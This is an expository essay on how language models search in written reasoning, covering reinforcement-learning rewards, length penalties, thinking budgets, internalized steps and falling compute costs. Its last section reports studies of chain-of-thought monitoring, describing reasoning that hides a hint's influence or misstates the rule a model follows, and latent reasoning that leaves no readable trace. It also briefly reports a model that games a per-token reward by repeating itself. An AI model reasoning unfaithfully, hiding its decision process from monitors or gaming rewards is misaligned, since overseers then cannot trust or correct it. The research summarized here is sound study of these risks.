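A language model can get past the limit of a single forward pass by writing. Each token it writes starts another pass, which can read all the text so far. A model with 126 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 126,000 layers in sequence. Only the token itself returns from the top layer to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it carries at most 17 bits. But the text also serves as a memory, so a model can write down an option, follow it for a few hundred tokens, reject it and go back to another.

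At first, users had to ask for such text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompts such as "think step-by-step" often improved models' arithmetic and logic. Later methods organised the text as a search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes three possible first steps, rates each as sure, maybe or impossible, and continues from the promising ones. If it starts with 13 − 9 = 4, it has 4, 4 and 10 left, and can finish with 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

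This fits the definition of search, although an outside program keeps track of the options. A reasoning model has to track them itself, in one continuous text. Either way, ordinary forward passes produce each proposal and rating, so written search still depends on the model's heuristics.

### How reward made models search in text

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, explain a common version. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and a checker marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then scores each answer against the group:

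advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps, so a habit such as checking a result becomes more common only if texts that contain it end in right answers more often.

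If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Reward can therefore strengthen search only where the model already sometimes succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that this kind of training mainly helps a model find reasoning paths it could already produce. Human-written text contains plenty of worked solutions and second thoughts, so a model trained to predict it presumably starts with some ability to search in writing.

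### Real search or a plausible path

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, describes reasoning text as a loop in which a model proposes an approach, develops it step by step and then checks it. It also describes failures in which some models list many approaches without pursuing any far enough, and others keep checking after reaching the right answer.

Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are a rough sign that a model is changing course. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, counted them in DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers to the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Right answers contained 85 such words on average, and wrong answers contained 361. We would expect this pattern from a model that keeps searching when it fails, but also from one that repeats itself without making progress. The researchers then trained the model to write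 less. Its wrong answers shrank from 736 steps to 131 and its right ones from 245 to 108, while its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the apparent exploration had not been helping.

Another test of the text is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had three reasoning models make decisions such as whether a patient has diabetes. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, with and without reading the original reasoning. Reading it closed 30% to 38% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without it and perfect accuracy. Knowing each model's most common answer would have closed 64% to 73%. When the model's decision differed between the two patients, reading the text made predictions 2 to 3 points worse.

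The text these models write is some evidence of how they decide, but it reveals little about what would change their decisions, so it is only weak evidence that they really compare alternatives. However, a model may be able to judge a short patient record in one forward pass, without needing the reasons it writes. In a long mathematical problem, later steps often depend on results that the model could not have reached without writing.

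### What each token costs

Unlike search within a forward pass, written search adds to the computation needed to run the model, and the amount can rise quickly. Suppose there are three options at each step and each partial solution takes 50 tokens. A complete search three steps deep has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 partial solutions and takes about 2,000 tokens. One six steps deep has 1,092 and takes about 55,000. A model that keeps only the best option at each of the six steps examines 18 partial solutions and writes 900 tokens. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that practical systems make compromises like this, and that they may drop the right path early if the model judges partial solutions badly.

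*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that the usual reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model uses 50 tokens or 2,000, unless developers add a length penalty.

### Cutting the text

Liu and colleagues used the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any answer longer than a fixed limit. They set the limit at 4,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 6,000 for Nemotron-8B, a stronger model.

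| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| Nemotron-8B, MATH | 95.4% | 95.0% | 3,069 | 1,843 |
| Nemotron-8B, AIME 2024 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 9,899 | 3,867 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B lost nothing on either test. Nemotron-8B lost more on the harder AIME problems than on MATH. The researchers suggest that their public training problems were too easy for it.

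Earlier attempts at this often lost accuracy, and Liu and colleagues found part of the reason. Early in training, all 16 of the model's answers to many problems ran over the limit. Nearly half of the problems gave no reward, so training favoured easy problems that the model could already solve briefly. The team fixed this by leaving out any problem on which the 16 answers were all right or all wrong.

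To find which problems need long reasoning, He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and compared the short answers with the long ones. Accuracy varied most with length on questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and it peaked near the average length of the right answers. Accuracy varied little with length on easy questions and on those the model almost always got wrong. The value of computation predicts this pattern, since more thought is worthwhile only if it could change the result. The comparison doesn't prove that length caused the differences in accuracy, because an answer may be long because the model was already failing to find a solution.

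The team used this to design a reward that adjusts itself. For each question, it compares the shorter half of the 16 answers with the longer half and favours whichever length did better. Across four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.4%, while its average answer length fell from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy to 54.8% and cut the average length to 7,767 tokens. That training also put some pressure on length, because no answer could exceed 6,144 tokens.

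Cruder rewards had odd effects. When He and colleagues penalized Qwen3-4B for every token, its answers first got shorter and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer. The model learned to repeat itself when they rewarded every token instead.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that suggests search queries, gives the clearest case of a model falling back on shortcuts. Its developers note that a short text may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under constant pressure to be brief, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to base its suggestions on the input.

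### Choosing how much to think

A model can also learn to set its own budget, as the planning gate did in real-time games. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to choose no, short or long reasoning at the start of each answer. Its average answer fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. The brief answers were more accurate than the long ones, which suggests the model was saving long reasoning for harder problems. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, instead stop a model from outside when it seems confident or the problem looks unsolvable.

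Models do much worse when several problems share one token budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions that showed the points for each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used up their tokens on the early ones, although a good strategy would be to start with questions that offer many points for little work. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. The five open-weight models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones.

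The models did spend more tokens on harder questions, but this effect weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a problem and do not plan for it. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly but did not make them favour valuable questions.

This seems to be a gap in training rather than a fixed limit. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught models to estimate how many tokens a problem would take and to skip those not worth attempting. Under a strict token limit shared across problems, the models scored up to five times as high in mathematics as the best alternative built on the same model.

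### Training on the results of search

Developers can also amortise search by training a network to imitate its results. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, did this in a loop. A network suggested moves and evaluated positions, a tree search used this output to find better moves, and training adjusted the network to match the search. The improved network then guided a stronger search. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations used only the imitation step.

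How much search a network can replace depends on the problem. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, used a similar loop on puzzles, including Blocksworld, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A network trained on fewer than 30 blocks could solve problems with 488 blocks without searching. Blocksworld has a simple rule that always works, which is to put the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Aichmüller and colleagues note that no perfect general policy exists for Sokoban, so the network's estimates are more useful there for guiding search than for replacing it.

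### Moving written steps into the weights

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used counting tasks to test whether a procedure keeps its structure when a model stops writing it out. In one task, a network reads 25 numbers and keeps a running total that goes back to 0 after 6. Given 5, 4 and 6, the totals are 5, 2 and 1. The researchers first trained networks to write every total, then removed the written totals one at a time until only the final answer was left.

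Small networks almost never learned the task from final answers alone, but they learned it easily with the written totals. After the gradual removal of those totals, networks with four layers often gave the right answer at once. Four layers cannot do 25 additions one after another, so these networks must have reorganised the calculation. For the same number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, which suggests that they learned to do many operations in parallel.

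The new method was less reliable. When the researchers changed how they chose the numbers, networks that wrote out their totals still did well, but those trained to work without writing them out often failed. In two runs they show in detail, accuracy on the changed inputs fell as the researchers removed more of the text. The networks that failed had apparently learned shortcuts that suited the training examples.

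Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that written steps can make a hard rule such as parity learnable. Finding only some of the relevant positions normally doesn't help with parity. But if the training text gives the parity of the first position, then of the first two, and so on, each position the network finds improves its predictions. A simplified one-layer network can then learn the rule in a reasonable time and give the answer directly for every possible input. The proof relies on a built-in component that calculates parity, which may be why the simplified network avoids the errors seen in the experiments.

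These tasks involve no choice between alternatives, so they show what can happen to a sequence of steps but not to a search. Coding agents do something closer to search. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 500 real software problems to fix. They then trained it on 576 successful attempts by another model, using either the planning stage of each attempt alone or both the planning and coding stages.

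| Training | Problems solved without a written plan | Problems solved with its own written plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning stage only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and coding | 52.8% | 55.8% |

After training, the model did better without a plan than it had with one before training. The researchers conclude that it had learned planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. But the planning stage averaged about 25 turns per problem, much of it spent exploring the code, so the model may mainly have learned to navigate code. The study did not include a model trained on successful attempts without plans, which would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

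The skill also depended on the software the model worked in. When the model didn't write out a plan, training raised its score by 10 points in the software used for training, but by only 1.6 and 3.8 points in two other programs. As in the counting experiments, the absorbed procedure worked best in familiar conditions.

### Cheaper thought, deeper search

Prices are falling fast enough to offset many of these savings. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. A budget of $1 a question would have bought three attempts at the earlier price and 2,500 at the later one.

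Search gets deeper much more slowly than it gets cheaper, because the number of options multiplies at each step. If the cost of examining an option also falls 13-fold a year, fixed spending buys the following:

| Years | Options examined | Extra steps with 2 options each | With 3 options | With 30 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times as many | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 169 times as many | 7.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
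| 3 | 2,197 times as many | 11.1 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

As token prices fall, a model that examined all of the roughly 30 legal moves in a chess position would search less than one move deeper each year for the same money, while a model whose heuristics narrowed the choice to two would search almost four moves deeper. Falling prices therefore make good heuristics more useful, as well as making more search affordable.

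The table is probably too generous, because part of the fall in the cost of reaching a score comes from models needing less text. The rate of decline also varies. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of 24.5-fold a year for MATH problems and 3.2-fold for the harder AIME.

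Budgets would have to shrink very quickly to cancel this out. A company that halved its spending per question every year could still buy 6.5 times as much computation each year at the 13-fold rate. At OpenAI, at least, internal spending on AI coding is instead "soaring" (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Shortening a model's reasoning can let it search more while using fewer tokens. To get at least one right answer to 80% of the AIME problems, the original DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had to write 64 answers to each, which took 229 seconds. After Liu and colleagues trained it to be brief, it needed 128 answers but only 52 seconds. Based on average answer lengths, it used about 450,000 tokens per problem instead of 1.1 million. Using this method still requires a way to identify a right answer among the 128.

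### Reading what a model is aiming at

Anyone can read a search that a model writes out as text, whereas researchers needed probes and interventions to find the Sokoban agents' plans, or a rhyme that a language model had chosen in advance. The text may include the goal, the options and the reason for rejecting each one, so it may reveal that the model is working towards something its developers did not intend.

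Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether training models to be brief makes such influences harder to spot. They added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a statement that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a certain answer. In other tests, they showed the model a user's political views before it gave advice. A second model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The second model usually did about as well after the training as before, probably because mentioning a hint takes only a sentence. Detection got worse mainly when the reasoning had shrunk to a small fraction of its former length.

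The same training did more damage to the models' consistency. In 11 of 15 cases, the reasoning became less useful for predicting the models' decisions, mostly because they started giving different answers to the same question. Before training, one model called every patient with a diabetic glucose level diabetic, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it called such patients diabetic in 91% of samples, and it also called about a quarter of patients with normal glucose diabetic. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, so a reader would have trusted a rule that the model no longer followed reliably.

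A model that learns to do its steps internally, or that searches without writing, leaves no text to read. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a language model that runs the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model compared answers and sometimes changed its choice without writing any of this out. Its internal probabilities first spread over several answers and then settled on one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another, and the answer it dropped was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the right one. When the researchers made the wrong answers easier to rule out, this exploration became 54% shorter.
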